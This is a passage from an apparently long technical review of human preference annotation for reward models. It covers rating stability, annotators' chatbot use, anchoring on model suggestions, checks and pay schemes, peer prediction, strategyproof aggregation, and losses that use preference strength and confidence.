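Different kinds of unstable ratings need different remedies. A developer can drop ratings of greetings, but a question that people answer differently depending on what comes to mind needs clearer instructions. If an annotator wavers between calling the Kanye reply "balanced" and "evasive", the developer should state in the guidelines which description applies.

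The 44 cases were chosen because the scores differed, so they can't show how common the problem is. In a wider search for very similar items rated by the same person, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were rated at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the least consistent annotators had very few pairs each. Their individual rates would then be unreliable, so the 19.9% is the safer figure.

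The researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, to test the effect of wording. They judged three pairs of prompts to have the same meaning. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100, the maximum, in one wording and 0 in the other.

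Ghafouri and colleagues think that inconsistency doesn't cancel out over many annotators. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent however carelessly they read, so the filter may have selected strict annotators as well as careful ones. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such filtering improves a reward model.

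The broader argument has good replies. The researchers accept that people often have stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. In both datasets, most of the paired ratings were close. Inconsistent choices can also be informative. Someone who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula represents well. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained annotators found some pairs too ambiguous to choose between with confidence, yet reward models trained on verified labels with clear guidelines improved substantially.

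Annotators' reasons are also informative. VariErr's annotators still accepted 89% of their own reasons at least a month later, and in Wu's experiment more people described their real choice than defended the false one.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that even annotators who pass attention checks make inconsistent choices. Inattention therefore doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, though people can pass an obvious check and still skim a long answer.

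Both sides' evidence supports measuring stability for each kind of question. Repeating a pair after a few days tests whether the preference lasts (in the small study, 68% of choices did). Rewording the prompt tests whether the wording decided the choice, and reversing the order of the answers tests whether their position did. Annotators who show no position bias may still rely on other shortcuts. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, annotators showed no significant preference for either position but tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate.

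### Reasons written by a chatbot

An annotator may have a stable preference and still use a chatbot to write the explanation for it. The explanation may be accurate, but it isn't evidence of why the annotator chose the answer, and a model trained on it is learning from another model.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured chatbot use in an online survey about drones that 250 people took in July and August 2025. The survey page recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. The researchers suspected chatbot use when someone copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using one. On the same five-minute survey, these criteria flagged 8% of participants from Prolific and 83.7% of those from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, even though all of them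 had approval rates above 98% on their platform.

Across the conditions that allowed pasting, the suspected users differed from the rest as follows:

| | Suspected chatbot users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of an answer to one open question | 31 words | 12 words |
| Median number of themes in that answer | 4 | 1 |
| Used more than one word for the shape of a red ball | 41.3% | 5.9% |
| Passed a reading comprehension question | 67.4% | 90.9% |
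| Median time for the survey | 607 seconds | 372 seconds |

A project that pays more for detailed reasons, or keeps only those with several points, would therefore tend to select chatbot text. Speed is also a poor filter. The suspected chatbot users in the drone survey were, if anything, slower than the other respondents, although that difference could be due to chance. However, when Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 28 of the 44 who had seen chatbot text in their data named unusually fast work as a sign of it.

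Those 44 were among 100 researchers who had paid crowdworkers for free text. The figure counts researchers who noticed the problem and doesn't measure what share of annotators use chatbots. Velutharambath and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used chatbots on text-writing tasks, and that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them. None of these figures comes from professional annotators comparing chatbot answers. The range from 8% to 84% suggests that each project has to measure its own rate.

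Measures to prevent chatbot use help only somewhat. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Another 13.7% of responses, some perhaps from the same people, had no keystroke record, which suggests that participants had tampered with the page. The researchers estimate that at least 27.5% may still have used a chatbot. On Prolific, they asked one group not to use AI, and the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none. That could be chance, but adding the request takes little effort.

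The paste record is also inconclusive, because it flags people who draft their answers in another program and misses those who retype a chatbot's text. Velutharambath and colleagues consider automatic detectors too unreliable to establish whether a chatbot wrote an answer. A developer can use these signs to decide which reasons to question, and then ask the annotator to point to the passage the reason is about.

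### Seeing a model's verdict first

Developers sometimes show annotators a model's ranking before they make their own. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the training of a model that works with images and text. Reward models first ranked the candidate answers as "initial guidance" for the annotators, who then ranked the answers themselves, highlighted faults and explained them. The report claims that this made the judgments more consistent and objective, but annotators who copy the same suggestion will also be consistent, and the report offers no comparison with unaided annotators alongside the claim.

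Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing a model's suggested labels affects annotators. They had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme, with five people for each quotation. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form, and others saw none.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
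|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's accuracy (F1) when the people's labels are the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 (text suggestions) |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns of the third row. Its score rose because people's labels had moved closer to its own, so the answer key now partly reflected the labels it was supposed to test. The number of quotations under one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

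People who saw the suggestions took longer, partly because they also answered a question about how useful the suggestions were. They were more confident in their work, which is a problem for any project that uses stated confidence to decide which labels to trust. They failed comprehension questions no more often than people who saw no suggestions, so attention checks won't detect this kind of influence.

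Labelling themes is different from ranking answers, and trained annotators may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. But the Seed1.5-VL method is riskier in one respect, because its labels train the next reward model. If the current reward model gives the higher score to the painkiller answer with the wrong dose, an annotator who is only 70% sure may accept that ranking, and the next reward model then learns the same mistake from a human label.

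Model suggestions are still useful after the annotator has decided. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had chosen their own. An expert later reviewed the items on which people and model had disagreed. The labels people had applied were usually right, but they had often missed about half of the labels that belonged. For example, the model labeled someone who complains "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as probably vegetarian, which people had overlooked. Because the review covered only disputed items, it overstates how much people miss in general. A project that stores both the first judgment and any revision can use the model to find missed labels and still measure how much it changed people's judgments.

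### A checklist

The first three checks have to be in the annotators' queue before work starts. The fourth uses the finished records.

1. **Repeats.** Show each annotator some pairs again after several days, with the answers in reverse order. With 50 repeats and a true rate of 80%, the measured rate will usually fall between about 69% and 91%. That is too rough for ranking individual annotators, but results from many people can show which kinds of question produce unstable choices. Use some reworded prompts as well.
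2. **Planted swaps.** Run these in a small pilot, with consent and a full explanation afterwards, as Wu did. Include a button for "This isn't the answer I chose", so that people who notice can easily report it, and include both close and clear pairs. Put the swaps at the end of the session, because earlier experiments found that people's later choices can shift towards the option they were tricked into defending. Keep the resulting reasons out of the training data.
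3. **Attention checks.** Use about ten pairs with known answers that look like normal work, and allow one mistake. Spread them out, since people tire.
4. **Comparison of reason with response.** Hide the label and have a reviewer decide which answer the reason supports. Then look for the passage that each point refers to. Return a mismatch to the annotator for correction, and ask for a specific point if the reason would fit either answer.

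If annotators can see a model's suggestions, project teams should hide them for a random tenth of the pairs and compare the labels. Teams should also record pasting from the start and tell annotators about it. Someone who fails one check may have made a slip, so teams should look at their other records before removing any of their work. Among labels that fail a check, those on close pairs should get a second opinion first, because errors on close pairs did the most damage in Wu's reward models.

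## Paying and weighting annotators who may misreport

Some annotators knowingly record labels they have no grounds for, mainly to save effort or to steer the model. An annotator paid a fixed sum per pair earns more per hour by clicking without reading. An annotator who thinks chatbots should never give medical advice might always vote for the less informative answer, regardless of the guidelines.

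Pay can help when annotators skimp on effort, because someone who clicks at random doesn't mind which answer wins. It usually does little to stop annotators who want to steer the model. They may read every word, pass every attention check and give the same answers when asked again. The company then has to limit how far one person's labels can move the result, or make it expensive to move.

| Method | Motive | What it relies on | Evidence |
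|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions with a bonus | Saving effort | Pairs with known answers | Paid annotators on Prolific |
| Repeated pairs, with pay for consistency | Saving effort | Preferences that last | Calculations and simulations |
| Weighting by reliability | Saving effort | Several labels per item | Real records, since 1979 |
| Choices between a stronger and a weaker model | Saving effort | A known gap between the models | Simulated users |
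| Peer prediction | Saving effort | Annotators who don't collude | Experiments with people, with mixed results |
| Medians | Steering | Many annotators | Proofs |
| Charges for influence | Steering | Annotators who accept being charged | Proofs |

### How many checks it takes

*How Humans Help LLMs* describes an annotator who reads a certain share of pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. On the pairs they read, they choose A as often as people in general do. The usual way to monitor such a person is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. Under this model:

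chance of agreement = ½ + 2c(p − ½)(q − ½)

*c* is the share of pairs the annotator reads carefully, *p* is the share of people who prefer A, and *q* is the chance that the expert chooses A. If people are evenly split, *p* is ½ and the agreement rate is 50% no matter how many pairs the annotator reads carefully.

The paper instead proposes giving annotators some pairs twice and counting how often they repeat their choice. This needs no expert and doesn't penalise unusual tastes. The table applies the model to two annotators, one who is always careful and one who is careful on 80% of pairs. The last column is the number of checks needed to tell them apart, with about a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

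| Check | Agreement, always careful | Agreement, careful on 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, on pairs where 90% of people prefer the same answer | 82.0% | 75.6% | about 440 |
| Expert, on pairs where 60% do | 52.0% | 51.6% | about 170,000 |
| Repeats, if careful people repeat 99% of choices | 99.0% | 89.2% | about 60 |
| Repeats, if careful people repeat 68% of choices | 68.0% | 64.4% | about 1,900 |

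Real datasets contain both clear and close pairs. For three public preference datasets, the paper estimates that an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. A fourth dataset, Skywork, needed far fewer checks because most of its pairs are clear. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, checking several hundred of them takes so much expert time that the company might as well have the experts do the labelling.

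In the paper's calculations, repeating questions works better than expert checks over a wide range of settings. This result depends on how often careful annotators give the same answer again. The paper's pay calculations assume 99%, but participants in the small three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices. Asking again after an hour would raise the rate, but partly because people would remember what they clicked.

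Someone who always picks the longer answer will also pass every repeat, even when the order of the answers is reversed. The model does not account for this because it assumes that careless annotators choose at random.

### Test questions with known answers

Test questions can catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer, as long as the longer answer is sometimes wrong. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive two requirements for such questions. Nearly all careful readers should give the same answer, which makes each question informative. The questions should also look like ordinary work, so that annotators can't save their effort for the test.

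The researchers used a reward model to select questions and tried them on paid annotators on Prolific. The questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than explicit instructions such as "click B" did. This evidence from real people concerns detecting carelessness, and doesn't by itself show that a bonus makes annotators more careful. Questions selected this way also inherit the reward model's biases. If the model favours long answers, a person can get many of the "obvious" pairs right by choosing the longer text.

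Liu and colleagues also describe a second kind of carelessness, in which the annotator reads everything hastily. In the Bradley–Terry formula, haste shrinks every score gap by the same factor. The table shows the chance of choosing the better answer for an annotator who skims, which halves every gap, and for one who skips half of the pairs and decides those by coin toss.

| Test question | Careful | Skims everything | Skips half |
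|---|---|---|---|
| Very clear (score gap of 6) | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74.9% |
| Fairly clear (score gap of 2.4) | 91.7% | 76.9% | 70.8% |

On ten very clear questions with one mistake allowed, the person who skips half the pairs passes about 24% of the time, but the one who skims passes 92% of the time. If skimming is a concern, a project also needs some fairly clear questions. It should judge annotators on those by their overall rate of correct answers, because even careful people will get some wrong.

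### A bonus or pay for each passed check

A company that can check annotators' work can tie pay to the results. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a bonus contract, which adds a fixed sum if the annotator passes enough checks, with a linear contract, which pays a small amount for each check passed. In the invented example below, there are 50 checks. The bonus contract adds $20 for passing at least 45, and the linear contract pays 40 cents for each one passed.

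| Average pass rate | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Expected linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | $0.01 | $14.00 |
| 80% | 4.8% | $0.96 | $16.00 |
| 90% | 61.6% | $12.32 | $18.00 |
| 95% | 96.2% | $19.24 | $19.00 |

The bonus strongly rewards an improvement from 80% to 90%, but gives someone at 70% almost no reason to reach 80%. It also depends heavily on luck. An annotator who passes 90% of checks on average still loses the bonus 38% of the time. People generally dislike such risks, so the company has to offer more money to keep annotators.

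The paper compares each contract with an ideal case in which the company can see effort directly. With *n* checks, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus contract and 1/n under the best linear one. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to 44% of its size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. No contract can shrink the loss faster than 1/n. These rates don't determine how large the loss is to begin with, so a bonus could still be cheaper when there are few checks.

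Earlier work by Frick and colleagues (2023) favoured bonuses because it assumed that workers choose among a few distinct levels of effort. A bonus threshold can separate careful from careless workers very reliably if there are no levels in between. But annotators can also reduce their effort slightly, and a threshold barely penalises this.

If annotators cared only about their average pay and not about risk, a single check would be enough in theory, because a large enough reward would make up for how rarely the company checked. However, some annotators might have to owe money.

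The paper supports its results with proofs, simulations and calculations on existing preference data, but no annotators worked under either contract. The theory also assumes that the company knows how annotators weigh money against effort, which it would have to find out by trying different pay rates.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A company that can't change what it pays can still give reliable annotators more influence. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability without an answer key, using patient records in which clinicians had disagreed. A simple version works as follows:

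1. Take the majority label for each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Recompute the answers, giving accurate annotators more weight.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

For a choice between two labels, the right weight for an annotator with accuracy *p* is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, someone who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, and someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One 90% annotator therefore outweighs two 70% annotators who chose the other label, since their weights total 1.69, but the probability that the 90% annotator is right is only 62%. A third 70% annotator on the other side would reverse the result.

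These weights are only as accurate as the accuracy estimates. If an annotator gets 18 of 20 test questions right, their true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 97%, so their weight could be from about 0.85 to 3.5.

The method also assumes that each item has one right answer and that annotators make mistakes independently. If several annotators ask the same chatbot for the painkiller dose and get the wrong answer, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy and lowers that of the colleague who read the leaflet. On questions of taste, the method treats a minority view as error and gives it less and less weight, just as peer validation can delete the labels of someone who reads the task differently.

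### Rating unpaid users

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to their question and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to choose carefully, and the company can't easily add test questions to their conversations. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose generating the two answers with models of different quality. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answer more often than users who click at random.

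Suppose a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model 74% of the time. A user who is attentive half the time and otherwise clicks at random would choose it 50% + 0.5 × 24% = 62% of the time, and one who always clicks at random would choose it 50% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, these users would choose the stronger model about 37, 31 and 25 times. A version of the repeated estimation that Dawid and Skene used then gives the probability that each user is attentive.

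A company can't tell from users' choices alone how attentive they are. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive to a small difference between the models or attentive only 20% of the time to a difference that everyone can see. The company therefore has to measure the difference separately. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs, but if 74% of 50 labels favor the stronger model, that figure could be off by 12 points either way.

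The experiment tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. A language model was then trained with direct preference optimization, either on all the data or on data from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original.

| Attentive choices that favour the stronger model | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
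|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

As expected, filtering on the estimates does not help when the models are equally good. On other prompts and mixtures of users, the gain ranged from one to six percentage points. Filtering out more users removes more noise but leaves less data, so the best cut-off depends on how many users are careless.

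Real users may be harder to sort than simulated ones, who all shared the reward model's preferences. A person who likes the weaker model's short answers would look inattentive, and the filter would discard a preference the developer could have learned from.

### Paying when there is no answer key

The simplest form of peer prediction pays two annotators for agreeing, but this can reward lying. Suppose two annotators independently judge whether an answer is good or bad, with these probabilities:

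| | Second sees "good" | Second sees "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| First sees "good" | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| First sees "bad" | 0.12 | 0.08 |

An annotator sees "bad" 20% of the time, and both annotators see "bad" 8% of the time. When one annotator sees "bad", the chance that the other also sees "bad" is therefore 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4, and the chance that they see "good" is 0.6. If agreement pays $1 and the other annotator is honest, saying "good" earns 60 cents on average, while truthfully saying "bad" earns 40 cents.

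*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) corrects for this by using each annotator's report to predict their colleague's. A report of "bad" becomes a 40% prediction that the colleague will say "bad", and a report of "good" becomes a 15% prediction. The company scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. An annotator who has seen "bad" expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting it and 0.30 for reporting "good". The company has to know the probabilities in the table beforehand to make these predictions.

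*A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids that requirement by asking people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. People earn more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. The method needs an extra question and many respondents, and it assumes that they all start from the same background beliefs.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) instead uses the fact that annotators label many items. It pays two annotators for agreeing on a shared task and subtracts their agreement across different tasks, where they can match only by habit or chance.

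| What both annotators do | Agree on the same task | Agree across different tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Say "good" if the answer is long, as half of them are | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The subtraction also removes the incentive to lie about a single item. An annotator who sees "bad" and reports it expects 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, where the subtracted 0.2 is how often an honest colleague says "bad" on other tasks. Reporting "good" would give an expected 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

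This result assumes that the tasks are similar and that annotators cannot tell which ones they share. When one annotator sees "bad", a colleague must be more likely than usual to see "bad" too. Each annotator must also expect the others to be honest.

The last row of the table shows the collusion problem. Annotators who agree to judge by length earn more than six times as much as honest ones, because length varies from task to task and anyone can check it. Annotators can also agree on wrong judgments without conspiring, since those who paste the answers into the same chatbot will all repeat its mistakes. Test questions help because annotators who judge by length will fail the ones where judging by length gives the wrong answer.

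The rewards for honesty are also small. If careful reading takes effort that an annotator values at 20 cents, a $1 stake earns back only 8 of those cents, so the company would have to stake more than $2.50 per task. Even over 100 tasks, an honest pair would end up with a negative total about 9% of the time by chance.

Preference data breaks one of the assumptions. An annotator who dislikes padding, but knows that most colleagues like long answers, does not expect them to prefer the short one, and can earn more by voting with the majority.

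Experiments have produced mixed results. Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, had online workers play a repeated game with peer-prediction payments. Players learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, while most players without such payments told the truth. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, found that psychologists admitted to more misconduct when Prelec's scoring determined a donation to charity. Neither experiment involved comparing chatbot answers.

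### Scoring written reasons

A program can't just count agreements between written reasons, because the wording differs. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to read one person's report and predict another's. In the painkiller case, a reason such as "B's daily maximum looks wrong" should make it easier to predict that a colleague will write "B gives twice the dose", while "Good response" would hardly help. The paper proves that reporting carefully and honestly is approximately the best strategy if the others are honest too and the language model predicts well enough.

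On ICLR reviews, the expected scores separated human reviews from GPT-4 reviews, and GPT-4 reviews from GPT-3.5 reviews. A variant that also uses a synopsis penalised the language models' reviews more strongly. This is encouraging for projects where annotators might paste in text from a language model, but the test used existing reviews, so it can't show how reviewers would write if their pay depended on the score. They might stick to objections that every colleague is likely to raise, since a reviewer gains little by reporting a fatal error that a colleague's review doesn't mention.

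### Annotators who want to change the model

Suppose three annotators rate how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Two of them report 4 and 5. The third wants 8, and reporting that honestly gives an average of 5.67. Reporting 10 instead raises the average to 6.33, which is closer to 8. The median is 5 in both cases, and the third annotator can change it only by reporting less than 5, which would lower it.

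Annotators face the same temptation to exaggerate wherever strong reports count for more, for example when a participant in *CoVal* rates a favourite criterion +10. They can also gain influence by submitting more reports. A small group of volunteers contributed much of the OpenAssistant data, and taking the median over labels would not stop one of them from dominating the result unless the developer first reduced each person's labels to one opinion.

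If two annotators find an answer acceptable and a third knows that it could cause serious harm, the median of their ratings ignores how strongly the third objects.

Language models also have many qualities at once, which gives annotators more ways to mislead. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both qualities, while answer B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. If both annotators report honestly, A wins by a total of 1 to ¾. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's reported total falls to ½ and B wins. The first annotator's benefit then rises from ½ to ¾, and the other annotator's falls from ½ to 0.

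The researchers prove that two existing methods for combining people's preferences can be manipulated. In one of them, a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by exaggerating a preference about something nobody actually cares about.

### What honesty costs

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with *k* annotators achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit.

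The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one person fails when everyone else wants the opposite, and restricting the choice to two options fails when both are useless. More data doesn't fix either problem. But this limit is for worst-case preferences, and annotators who mostly agree would lose much less.

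To do better, the researchers settle for a method that leaves annotators only a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each annotator's comparisons, with one weight for each quality, such as detail or warmth.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each annotator, since the comparisons are noisy.
3. Take the median weight for each quality across annotators, for every plausible combination.
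4. Choose the chatbot behaviour whose worst score over those combinations is highest.

With three annotators whose weights for warmth are 0, 1 and 1, the median is 1. If the first annotator reports −1 instead of 0, the median stays at 1, but the average falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

The amount an annotator can gain by lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so four times as many comparisons halve the gain. The comparisons also have to cover everything the model might do, including behaviour that only a lying annotator would push it towards.

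The guarantee on the result's quality has two error terms. The first shrinks as more annotators join because their median gets closer to their average, though this may not happen if a minority feels strongly. The second grows with the number of annotators, so a project with four times as many people would need 16 times as many comparisons from each person to keep it constant.

The paper also assumes that developers can adjust each quality independently, but in practice a more detailed answer is usually longer. Commercial reward models are large neural networks and don't have a short list of weights. The paper's proofs cover a simplified setting, and it doesn't test the algorithm with real annotators or language models.

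### Charging annotators for their influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses payments to remove annotators' incentive to exaggerate. Each annotator states what probability each answer should get, and a formula combines their opinions by taking the lowest figure anyone gave for each answer and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. In the paper's example, one annotator wants 60% for answer A and 40% for answer B, while all the others want 20% and 80%. The lowest figures are 20% for A and 40% for B, which rescale to 33% and 67%. If the first annotator instead claims to want 87% for A, the combined figure for A rises to about 60%, which is what that annotator wanted.

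The example uses an extreme formula that gives each person nearly a veto. With ten annotators and a simple average, the same person could raise A from 24% to at most 28% by lying.

The remedy is to charge each annotator for the harm their report does to everyone else, using a scheme economists designed for auctions. The developer calculates how far the pooled result is from the others' reports, subtracts how far it would have been without the annotator's report, and charges the difference. The table applies this to the annotator who wants a caution score of 8 when the others report 4 and 5. It measures dissatisfaction with the result as squared distance and pools the reports by averaging, which minimizes the total squared distance.

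| Report | Average | Own dissatisfaction | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.67 | 11.11 | 0.06 | 11.17 |
| 8 (honest) | 5.67 | 5.44 | 2.72 | 8.17 |
| 10 | 6.33 | 2.78 | 6.72 | 9.50 |

An annotator who exaggerates still brings the result closer to what they want, but the charge rises faster than their dissatisfaction falls, so they do best by reporting honestly. Park and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the other annotators report.

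The scheme assumes that the developer can convert dissatisfaction into money at the right rate. It also charges honest people with unusual views the most, which could drive away the annotators who add the most variety.

Collusion defeats it too. Suppose a fourth annotator also wants 8. If both report 8, each bears a total cost of 4.08. If both report 10, each one's total cost falls to 3.08, because each exaggeration makes the other annotator's influence look less harmful.

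Park and colleagues acknowledge that most current training doesn't impose such costs. They suggest that a government could impose them through taxes, or a large company through lower payments to individual annotators. Their experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts, tested other parts of the paper and involved no charges.

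## Training on confidence and strength of preference

Checks and well-designed pay can improve annotators' labels, but standard training leaves out much of what annotators record. In the painkiller example, the annotator chose answer A, rated it "much better" (3 of 3) and was 70% sure. A standard reward model learns only from the choice. A developer can also use the strength and confidence ratings by changing the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit a label. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this number.

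### The standard loss

The Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator prefers A to B is usually written σ(gap), where the gap is A's score minus B's. If A currently scores 1 point more than B, σ(gap) is 73%.

Good scores make the choices that annotators actually recorded probable. A developer could therefore multiply the probabilities of all those choices and look for the scores that give the largest product. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the loss from this idea. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair then adds one term:

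standard loss = −ln σ(gap)

The gap here is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. At a gap of 1, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair affects the model during training. For the standard loss, the size of the slope is 1 − σ(gap), which is the probability the model gives to the rejected answer. It is 0.05 when the model favours the chosen answer by 3 points, 0.27 when it favours the chosen answer by 1 point, and 0.95 when it favours the rejected answer by 3 points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a way of concentrating on hard examples. But a mislabelled pair also looks like a hard example to a good model, because the model favours the answer wrongly marked as rejected. Wrong labels therefore have the strongest effect on the models that have learned the most.

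The standard loss keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores, however wide it already is, because its gradient never reaches zero. A pair with only one label has no contrary label of its own to limit the gap, though contrary labels on similar pairs can. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues went through their training pairs only once, because further passes overfit the model to those pairs and sharply raised its loss on others.

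### Strength inside or outside the formula

Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, brought strength of preference into the loss as a margin. The developer subtracts a number *m* from the gap before applying the formula:

margin loss = −ln σ(gap − m)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of margins tried for Llama 2 was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With these margins, the gap between the reward model's scores for two responses must be 3 points larger for a "significantly better" pair to have the same loss as a "negligibly better" pair.

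For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues moved the same number outside the formula and called the result the Scaled Bradley–Terry loss:

scaled loss = −m × ln σ(gap)

This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data. The table applies the losses to the painkiller pair, where *m* is 3. The number in brackets is how strongly each loss pushes towards a wider gap.

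| Current gap in favour of A | Standard | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (the model strongly prefers B) | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |
| 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |

Wang and colleagues object that the margin loss is high (2.13) at a gap of 1, where the model already prefers the right answer. They suspect that this could drive the model away from correct verdicts. The loss can't do this for the pair itself, because it always pushes the gap wider. At a gap of 1, it also pushes about as hard as the scaled loss. The two losses differ more at the extremes, where the margin loss keeps widening the gap on strong preferences that the model already gets right, while the scaled loss pushes hardest on those that it gets badly wrong.

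Wang and colleagues also expect annotation errors to affect the scaled loss less, since annotators probably make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better. That expectation is reasonable if strength of preference and confidence rise together. In the painkiller record they don't, and if the annotator has misremembered the packet, the scaled loss gives three times the weight to training the model towards the dangerous answer.

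### Confidence as a soft target

A soft target is a probability that the model should match, in place of a definite winner. If the annotator is 70% sure of A, the loss combines both possible verdicts in that proportion:

soft-target loss = −0.7 × ln σ(gap) − 0.3 × ln σ(−gap)

| Gap in favour of A | Standard loss | Soft-target loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.613 |
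| 3 | 0.049 | 0.949 |

The soft-target loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85, where the model gives A a 70% chance. At the current gap of 1, the soft-target loss pushes the scores slightly closer together, while the standard loss pushes them further apart. A tie can have a target of 50%, in which case the loss is lowest at a gap of zero. The standard loss can't represent ties because it is defined only for pairs with a winner.

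The target probability for preferring response A can come from one annotator's stated confidence, after correction for overconfidence, or from the share of several annotators who chose A. The calculation is the same either way, but the first reflects one person's uncertainty and the second reflects disagreement between people. If one annotator is 70% sure about a drug dose, checking the drug's leaflet can move the target close to 0% or 100%. If seven in ten readers prefer a poem, 70% may already be the right target.

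Developers have also derived soft targets from strength of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a method by Gunter and colleagues (2024) that gives each grade of preference a fixed probability, and offer 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% as example values for four grades. A "much better" label would have a target of 95%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.9. For the painkiller pair, the target would be near certainty even though the annotator had doubts.

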